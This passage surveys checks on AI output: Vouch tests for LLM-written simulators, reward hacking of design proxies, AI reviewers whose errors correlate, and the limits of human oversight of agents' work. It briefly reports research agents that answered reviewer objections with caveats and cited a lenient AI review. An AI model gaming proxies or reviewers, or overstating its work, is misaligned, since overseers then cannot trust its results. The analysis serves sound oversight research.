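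The nine cases that reached the twin show three of the four outcomes. Two produced incomplete evidence, although the system had translated both requests correctly, so it withheld a recommendation and asked for repairs. These two simulations took 277 seconds on average, against 128 for those that led to a recommendation, and the records contain no successful rerun. Three cases fell short on throughput, including the scissors case. In another of the three, the operator had required at least 120 instruments an hour from every line, and none of the three strategies met that target. The other four cases passed.

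Ko and Lin had no physical line to calibrate against, so nobody could say whether any of the nine fell outside the calibrated range. This matters when a strategy passes narrowly. One request required 90 instruments an hour, and the recommended strategy reached 91.59 in the twin. A real line 2% slower than the twin would miss the target.

All four records that reached human review passed, but they cover only three separate runs because one record reused another's evidence. The researchers designed the tests, acted as the operator and reviewed the records themselves. No wrong result reached them, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught one. Four records is also a very small sample, since four independent results would all pass one time in sixteen even if only half of all results deserved to pass.

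### Simulators that language models write

Language models can now write the simulator as well. The usual test of such a program is a history check, which runs it on recorded inputs and compares its output with what happened. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passed this test perfectly and was still wrong. Every applicant in its loan records had taken exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program ignored the recorded times and always used one day. When it was asked about an applicant who finished in one second, the time it gave was a full day too late. The records covered only one value of that input, so the program was not calibrated for the question.

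The team built Vouch, a software library that decides whether to release each what-if answer. A language model first turns the question into a structured change, stating which record changes and to what, and Vouch checks that change against the document that describes the process. Vouch then requires the simulator to reproduce the recorded run exactly. Next, it runs small tests of the same kind of change. For example, if the question alters how long a task takes, Vouch lengthens that task for a different case. That case's outcome must change, but nothing before the task may change. Any correct simulator would behave this way, so the test needs no answer key. Vouch also records each failure and blocks later questions that make the same kind of change to the same target.

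The pipeline releases an answer only if no test fails and at least one test that exercises the change passes, so it withholds the answer when no test can run.

The main results cover 62 simulators of factories, computer clusters, loan offices and pharmacies, written by two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The simulators produced 6,352 answers, of which 277 were wrong. Of those wrong answers, 207 remained after the history check alone and 5 remained after Vouch.

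| Why Vouch declined | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| The program didn't reproduce the recorded run | 70 | 277 |
| A test of this kind of change failed | 202 | 110 |
| No test could run | 0 | 43 |
| Total | 272 | 430 |

Of the 202, Vouch caught 44 with a test on the question itself and blocked 158 because the program had failed the same test earlier. This history check removed about four correct answers for each wrong one, because a single mismatch blocks every answer about that run. The targeted tests removed nearly two wrong answers for each correct one.

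The 43 answers that Vouch declined as untestable were all correct. In 37 of them, the change made no difference to the outcome, and Vouch could not test the change. Failing closed therefore caught no wrong answers here and withheld 0.7% of the correct ones, though nobody could have known that without the reference answers.

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 followed a change in routing probabilities, the odds that a case takes one path or another. These odds never vary in the records, so reproducing the records doesn't test them. One question was when a loan case would end if the odds at a certain decision became 30 to 70. All six Claude-written loan simulators from one platform returned the recorded time, 47,253 seconds, but the right answer was 207,014. Vouch detected that another case should now take a different path and that none of the simulators had moved it.

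Vouch's memory of past failures saved computing time but did not catch more errors. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had Vouch retest every question instead of relying on that memory, it caught the same wrong answers and released 71 more correct ones, while extra program runs rose from 1.54 to 1.92 per question. A stored rejection can therefore block a correct answer once the evidence behind it no longer holds.

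Almost all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from one of the three platforms that generated the simulators. On another, Vouch and the history check left the same number of wrong answers, and simulators from the third made no errors. The researchers also wrote the tests by hand for kinds of change they had foreseen. Claude models helped write both the simulators and the code for the reference answers, so a shared misreading could have gone unnoticed, although the team checked the references in several independent ways.

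The drawback of strictness was clearest after a change in the rules, when the team added one worker to a pool. Every simulator then failed the history check, so Vouch released nothing. This blocked the 47.1% of simulator answers that were wrong, but it also blocked correct answers to about half of all the questions. Another check compared each simulator's answer with one that a language model gave after reading the document, and released only answers on which the two agreed. It released answers to 47.4% of the questions, all of them correct. Escalating to this check would have recovered nearly every correct answer that Vouch withheld.

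### Proxy mismatch

Proxy mismatch occurs when a good score on a proxy doesn't lead to a good result on the real aim. Architecture 2.0 separates two causes. The proxy may be badly calibrated or too narrow, so it scores candidates wrongly even when nobody is optimising against it. Better data or wider coverage will fix that. Or an optimiser may exploit something the proxy fails to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Refining the proxy closes one gap, but the search can still find another, so the remedy is an independent check that can reject the top-scoring candidate.

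Memory chips, for example, must refresh their contents at regular intervals, which uses power. An optimiser given only a power budget can save energy by refreshing less often. The design then meets its budget, but repeated reads of one row may corrupt the rows beside it. A more accurate power estimate would confirm the saving but not reveal the fault.

Luck can make a design look better than it is, much as a gap in the proxy can. Suppose a thousand designs are equally good and each estimate carries a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The best-looking design will appear about 16% better than it is because the search picked the luckiest estimate. A fresh estimate of that design removes the effect of luck but not the error caused by a gap in the proxy.

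Engineers can find the cause by running the full test on the winners and some randomly chosen candidates. If the proxy is off by a similar amount for both groups, it needs calibrating. If it is accurate for the random candidates but wrong for the winners even on a fresh estimate, the search has probably found a gap in the proxy.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

Before engineers wire up a chip, they must place its macros, the large blocks that mostly hold memory. The full test of a placement routes every wire and checks whether signals arrive on time. This is slow, so placement programs usually optimise a proxy. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could place macros in under six hours. They claimed its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all key metrics. The program's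 score, called the proxy cost, combined estimates of wire length, density and congestion.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, disputed this after running the code that Google later released. They found that human experts and simulated annealing did better. Annealing is a decades-old method that tries random moves and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes. An earlier study inside Google had also favoured annealing.

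Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the reply, the critics had not pre-trained the program on other chips, had used too little computing power, and may have stopped some training runs before they settled. They had also tested older manufacturing processes than the one Google used. If those objections hold, the poor results come from a bad set-up and don't disprove Google's claim. The critics answer that nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiment because the company has never released all the code and data, which was still true in November 2025.

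To address the objections, the updated assessment uses the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024 as AlphaChip, doubles the recommended training, adds computing power and includes 7-nanometre designs. On Google's public test chip, the critics' AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published reference figures, which suggests that the critics ran it properly. Annealing scored slightly better than those runs.

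Across nine other tests, annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost in six and on final wire length in seven. AlphaChip did better on total lateness, the sum of the delays of all signals that miss their deadline. According to the text, it won six of the nine on this measure, but the published figures support only five. Such wins are weak evidence in either direction, because nine runs of Google's program on one design, trained from scratch, gave total lateness from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

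Some training runs never converged, and a run could fail even when an identical run on the same machine succeeded. Critics might blame the method for this, while defenders might blame the set-up. For their large designs, Cheng and colleagues allowed up to two more attempts before recording a failure. On a version of Google's test chip with four times as many macros, training from scratch failed three times, while the pre-trained AlphaChip finished after 189 hours. This supports Google's point about pre-training, although annealing took 10 hours and got a better score.

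This evidence seems strong enough to reject the claim that the method generally beats older ones. It can't show what happened on Google's unpublished designs. Cheng and colleagues also leave open how well the method scales and how much pre-training helps.

There is less doubt that the proxy is poor. Cheng and colleagues took 30 placements with good proxy costs for one design and ranked them by proxy cost and by total lateness. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Given two of these placements, the one with the better proxy cost would have less lateness about 55% of the time. The sample contained no terrible placements, so the proxy may still be able to weed those out.

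The problem extends beyond Google. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran six other AI placers through the whole design process and compared them with the default placer in an open-source tool. AutoDMP shortened the final wiring by 5% but raised total lateness by 54%. MaskPlace did worst on the usual proxy, estimated wire length between macros, which was 68% above the default, yet it had slightly less total lateness than the default. Only eight of the 20 circuits contain any macros, so these figures rest on few designs.

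Wang and colleagues also found that a standard estimate made after all the cells are in place predicts final wire length very well. Wire length is only weakly related to timing, because a chip can have short wires overall and a long one on its slowest path. Estimating wire length more accurately would therefore not help.

*PPAPlace* (Chen, 2026) instead changes the proxy by training a model to predict timing after routing, which the placer then optimises. This addresses the poor choice of measurement, but the optimiser can exploit gaps in the new estimate. The power to reject a placement should therefore stay with the full routing and timing test.

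## Can one AI model veto another's work?

Many results, such as a mathematical solution in ordinary English or a summary of a contract, have no simulator to test them and no rule that covers everything that matters. Pipelines increasingly pass these results to a second language model, which researchers call a reviewer, verifier or judge.

The reviewer reads the task and the proposed result, then returns "accept" or "reject", usually with written reasons. Some pipelines give the reviewer a veto by holding back any result it rejects. Others send the reasons to the model that produced the result, with an instruction to revise it. If nothing checks the revision, that model can return the same result and the pipeline will use it.

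### Is checking easier than solving?

People who favour AI reviewers argue that finding a fault can be easier than avoiding one. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but solving a hard one may take an hour. An AI reviewer can also run as fast as the generator and in as many copies, so results needn't pile up as they would with a human reviewer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how well language models check answers to nine sets of problems, from sudoku and school mathematics to general knowledge. For each pairing of a solver and a reviewer, they calculated the verifier gain:

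gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If 60% of a solver's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. A pipeline approaches this gain if it has the solver retry until the reviewer accepts an answer.

Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, so the two skills aren't entirely separate. But better solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in the same family. They made this mistake slightly less often with answers from other families. For the newest reasoning models, gains were smallest when a model reviewed its own work and largest when it reviewed another family's. Checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems.

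Lu and colleagues suspect that these models gain little from reviewing themselves because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### One solver, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, studied what happens after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Every reviewer judged these same 100 solutions, so none could benefit from seeing better answers. All the problems had numeric answers, so a program could grade them without another model's opinion. After a rejection, the solver read the critique and revised its answer once, and the revision became final without further review.

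One reviewer was the solver itself. The second, gpt-oss-20b, comes from a different model family, and Tanveer labels it mid-tier. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, can solve almost none of these problems. Tanveer didn't label any reviewer strong.

| Reviewer | Rejected, of 48 wrong answers | Rejected, of 52 correct answers | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
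| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Self-review caught the most errors, but only gpt-oss produced an improvement too large to attribute to chance. With so few problems, the difference between the two final scores, 58 and 64, could also be due to chance.

Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability governs targeting (which answers it rejects) but not repair skill (how often an answer is right after the solver changes it). The two reviewers differed sharply in targeting. Gemini rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss accepted, and the reverse never happened. Changed answers were right in 9 of 35 cases after Gemini's critiques and 12 of 24 after those from gpt-oss. A gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if the critiques were equally useful, so the study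 doesn't establish whether repair skill differs. Tanveer acknowledges this in the text, but the title reads like a finding of no difference.

The study also can't separate the effect of capability from that of model family, because it tests only one model at each capability level and each comes from a different family. gpt-oss may have done better because it differs from the solver, not because it is more capable. Llama's result is easier to interpret. It accepted 98 of the 100 answers, and in fluent mathematical prose it endorsed a solution that gave 6 where the right answer was 133.

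Self-review did little damage, mainly because the solver kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that self-review rejected. It changed the other three to wrong answers. In one case, the critique misapplied a fact about circles in triangles, and the solver replaced the correct answer, 17, with 7. The solver also returned nine wrong answers unchanged after self-review rejected them, and the pipeline used them.

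So none of these reviewers had a veto, and their ranking would change if they had. If the pipeline had withheld every rejected answer, it would have released 41 answers with self-review, 7 of them wrong, and 72 with gpt-oss, 21 of them wrong. Self-review would have withheld 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss but also 17 more correct ones, which is worthwhile if using a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. A reviewer that rejects too many answers is poor at prompting revisions but may be acceptable as a check on dangerous results.

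This comparison is unfair to gpt-oss, because 16% of its reviews hit a usage limit and came back unreadable. The pipeline counted these as acceptances, so gpt-oss may never have judged up to 16 of the 21 wrong answers. The rate was 29% in an early run, and Tanveer reduced it by showing all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could hide a mistake in an early step.

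Review also took a lot of computing. Solving a problem took 668 tokens (pieces of text, often short words) without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with gpt-oss as the reviewer. Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the total without changing any answers.

### What independence means

Let A and B be two reviewers who examine the same wrong results. B is independent of A if

P(B misses the error | A has missed it) = P(B misses the error)

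If reviewer B is more likely to miss an error that reviewer A missed than to miss errors overall, B tends to fail where A has already failed, which is where the pipeline needs B. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. If B misses 60% of the errors that A missed, six in a hundred do.

The same comparison can show whether a reviewer misses errors from its paired generator more often than errors from other generators, as Lu and colleagues found within model families.

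Engineers tested whether programs fail independently long before they tested language models for it. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

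Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

A shared mistake can make two programs' failures far from independent. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but overlooked one of the two cases in which the points line up. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The first program's chance of failing this way was therefore 231 in a million on an arbitrary input, but 100% on an input where the second had failed this way.

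The students hadn't copied from each other, and shared failures occurred across the two universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that no experiment had shown this. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had since tested 20 other programs and also found that failures weren't independent. Knight and Leveson added that they had rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently, not the use of several versions. In their data, groups of three failed far less often than single programs, at rates of about 0.00004 and 0.0007 respectively.

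In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

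Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one program caused more than half of all the failures and two others can easily outvote it. Voting did not correct the mistake the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how likely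 one model is to err when another has erred.

A reviewing model that checks an answer by working out its own will accept a wrong answer if the two match. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the weaker models appeared more accurate than they were. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in models that judged free-text answers without an answer key. The largest of three Qwen2.5 judges marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models whose answers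 resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

They also found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Models have improved greatly since these papers appeared. If the trend has continued, today's strongest reviewers share more of their errors with the strongest generators than these figures suggest.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures something closer to the definition of independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Based on Kohli's averages, a judge is wrong on about 32% of all items, but on about 59% of the items that another judge got wrong.

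A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 here.

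The panel got 72% of the items right, while a panel of equally accurate independent judges would have got about 94%. Its best member scored almost the same on this task and beat the panel on three others. But finding the best judge requires a set of known answers, so these results don't fully support using just one. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between them.

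Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

Other panels give similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that its panel of 21 judge configurations, which checked labels for online shopping data, was worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat each of its members, so correlated judges can be useful together.

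The sources disagree about how much it helps to use a reviewer from another model family. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's panel, the difference was small, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Choosing a reviewer from another family is a sensible precaution, but its independence has to be measured on the task in question.

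### Why agreement is not a veto

Different names and prompts don't make two models independent. Architecture 2.0 lists six things they may share, each of which can lead both to miss the same fault.

| What the models share | How both can miss the same fault |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same false statement |
| Model family | Both inherited a weakness from a common base model |
| Objective | Training rewarded both for answers that sound confident |
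| Tools | Both rely on a simulator that returns the wrong figure |
| Evidence | Both read a summary that omits the problem |
| Instructions | Both follow a specification that has the urgency scale backwards |

Only the first three concern how developers made the models. The rest depend on the pipeline, so two unrelated models can still fail together if they receive the same faulty input.

Agreement between two models, like plausibility, is weak evidence that a result is right if wrong results can have it too. Models that share the weakness that produced an error will agree either way. Architecture 2.0 calls such agreement consensus rather than rejection authority. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

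A majority vote also means that no single reviewer can veto a result. If one reviewer finds a real fault and eight don't, the result passes. A pipeline can instead let any reviewer block a result, but it then blocks every correct result that any reviewer wrongly rejects. The more these false rejections overlap, the fewer additional correct results are lost. In Tanveer's experiment, the one correct answer that gpt-oss rejected was among the 18 that self-review rejected, so giving both a veto would have withheld no more correct answers than self-review alone.

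A check that uses different evidence can add more than another reader of the same text. For example, a reviewer that runs the code may find a crash that reading would not reveal. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures such as n_eff can undervalue such a check, because its benefit may come from the few cases where the panel is split and one vote changes the outcome. Running the check only on close votes would save computing but miss all 29 of Kohli's unanimous errors.

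## Does human review stop wrong results?

A human reviewer may know things that are missing from the data and files AI reviewers share. This is a reason to use a person as the last check, but that knowledge only helps if the reviewer examines the result, notices what is wrong with it and can reject it without being overruled.

### What a person can add

A nurse who looked at the hospital list with the reversed urgency scale would see a sprained ankle ranked above a heart attack and know something was wrong, because nurses know what the list is for.

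Reviewers also know rules that nobody wrote down. For example, a change may pass all the tests but remove a feature that the documentation calls obsolete, and an engineer may remember that one large customer still relies on it. Reviewers can also judge consequences, such as whether a two-hour interruption to a payroll system would be a nuisance, as it is in most weeks, or a serious problem because payday is the next day.

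This knowledge matters most in cases the written rules don't cover. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied how people and automated systems share credit decisions and found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. A case study can show where people contribute, but not how many wrong decisions they stop.

### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table has drifted away from the data a model was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question in a conference-quality paper. The researchers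 who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then graded the agent's papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the drift paper a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help and supplied code to reproduce their results. Rerunning that code would probably not have exposed the main faults, which were in the reasoning. In the drift paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

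The agents' own AI reviewer had made much the same objection. It never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults the experts later found. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" and listed the fatal problems among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The experts were better at recognizing which faults were fatal. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

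Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether either kind of reviewer would have recognised a good one. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues reran the drift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they report no grade from the original authors for that run.

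Few reviewers have spent months on the exact question they are judging. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The conference could have rejected the two agent-written papers without an expert, because both exceeded the nine-page limit, which a script can check.

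### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence counts against it. A reviewer may accept a wrong result after overlooking a fault because the system didn't flag it, or after abandoning a correct judgement because the system's output contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore advice that is better than one's own judgement, and it leads reviewers to reject correct results.

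The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both among people who make hiring and lending decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

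Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained which model each person had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models about equally. Without AI, they had favoured women over men with similar profiles. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, but the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. People who knew the advice was biased and could refuse it still passed on some of the bias.

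They often rejected the AI's advice, though. Even when the AI's overall grade for an applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The two results are compatible because even a weak influence changes the totals for a group if it always pushes the same way. A veto depends on which advice people refuse, and they refused discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice.

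EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for this set-up, in which each participant earned about five euros and never met an applicant. A hiring panel choosing its own future colleagues might pay more attention.

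Even with good data, automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case. Proving it requires knowing what the reviewer should have decided, and people disagree about, for example, what a fair hiring decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

Many government policies depend on people to oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies, and 41 in the version published a year later. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, but the evidence suggests they can't. Workload is part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

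### When output doubles

Software development has the best records of how volume affects review. Programmers propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer.

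*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level in the tenth month. AI probably didn't cause all of that rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of about 1.5.

| Measure | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
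|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Received any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Received a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Received only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Received an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. Before the rise, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. If the two series start from similar baselines, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold.

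The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Since a good change may need no comment, nobody can tell from the record whether a silent approval was careful or reflexive.

Careful review also remained slow. Among merged changes that a human reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The company worked through its queue mainly by sending a smaller share of changes to this kind of review.

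He et al. describe the merge and revert rates as stable. A stable merge rate is limited evidence of review quality, because it measures only the share of proposed changes that get through. It would stay the same if reviewers stopped reading the changes but approved them as often as before. The rate also wasn't quite flat, since the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%, though some of those may have been abandoned rather than refused.

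Reverts, which undo a merged change, come closer to measuring missed faults. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to the right change and undoes that change instead of patching the fault. With heavy AI use, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

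Researchers compared what happened in the week after each merge. Authors followed AI-written changes with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than they did other changes, but they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often. This suggests that the authors were busier, more than that the code was faultier.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show whether human reviewers caught as large a share of the faults as before, because nobody planted known faults or re-examined a sample of approved changes. Even if people caught a smaller share, the AI reviewers may have caught what they missed, the code may have had fewer faults, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets,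 so it is hardly typical.

### How often people wave agents' work through

At that company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, and engineers merged AI-written ones at the same rate as others. Public repositories show less visible scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. When pull requests were discussed, agents wrote 72% of the comments. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody examined. The 61% also includes changes that maintainers never merged.

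*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests that people produced with AI and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Human-only work showed the reverse pattern. The second finding is more worrying, because one would expect reviewers to be most careful with people who don't know the code well.

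AI use alone may not explain the lack of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations and counts a change as reviewed if a person other than the author formally reviewed it. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may be responsible for most of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%, or to 40% in a fixed set of active repositories.

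All these figures concern finished code changes. They don't show how often people approve the individual commands an agent asks permission to run while it works.

### Losing the skill to object

Reviewers learn to spot faults by doing the work themselves and by encountering faults, and automation reduces both kinds of practice. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 results a day. If one in ten is wrong, they encounter about five faults a day. If the generator improves until one in a thousand is wrong, they encounter about one a month, after weeks in which approving was always correct. A better generator can therefore leave reviewers less prepared for the remaining faults, which may also be harder to spot.

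He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its output, and that those skills are concentrated among experienced developers. Their own study didn't measure skill. But where AI writes nine in ten pull requests, junior engineers have far fewer chances to become the experienced reviewers the company will need later.

### Review bundles

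A review bundle contains what a reviewer needs to make a decision: the proposed change, the results of completed checks, a plan for releasing the change in stages, and a plan for undoing it.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks and online services, gives an example that suits this format. A service slows down after a routine update, and an agent has to find the cause and propose a remedy. Its bundle might contain a proposal to switch off one new feature, the measurements that point to that feature, and the results of checks that the change breaks no network policy. The release plan might apply the change to 1% of traffic first and reverse it automatically if errors rise.

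A bundle of check results saves the reviewer from repeating the mechanical checks and leaves time to judge whether the change makes sense. A staged release limits the harm if the reviewer approves a bad change. The bundle can also encourage automation bias, since a page of passed checks looks like a reason to approve. If the agent writes the summary, it may leave out a measurement that conflicts with the rest. The bundle should therefore link to the checks' original output and list what nobody tested.

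Bilal and colleagues propose an "assurance contract" that ties similar requirements to the agent's level of authority. For each level, it specifies which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must produce, which checks it can't bypass, and how it must handle release, reversal and record-keeping. They haven't tested the contract. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a live system, where a reviewer's veto matters most.

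### What an approval covers

Even a careful review is wasted if the pipeline uses a different version from the one the reviewer approved. For example, an agent might edit a line of code after a reviewer has approved the change, and the pipeline might merge the new version under the old approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that prevents this by treating an approval as part of the transaction it authorises.

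The design stores each decision in a ledger, a log where the system can add entries but can't change old ones. A small program called the adapter holds the only credential for the irreversible action, such as merging code or publishing an article. Before acting, the adapter looks up the approval and checks what it is bound to.

| The approval is bound to | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the exact version approved | Somebody changes the result after the review |
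| The evidence shown to the reviewer | Nobody can later establish what the reviewer saw |
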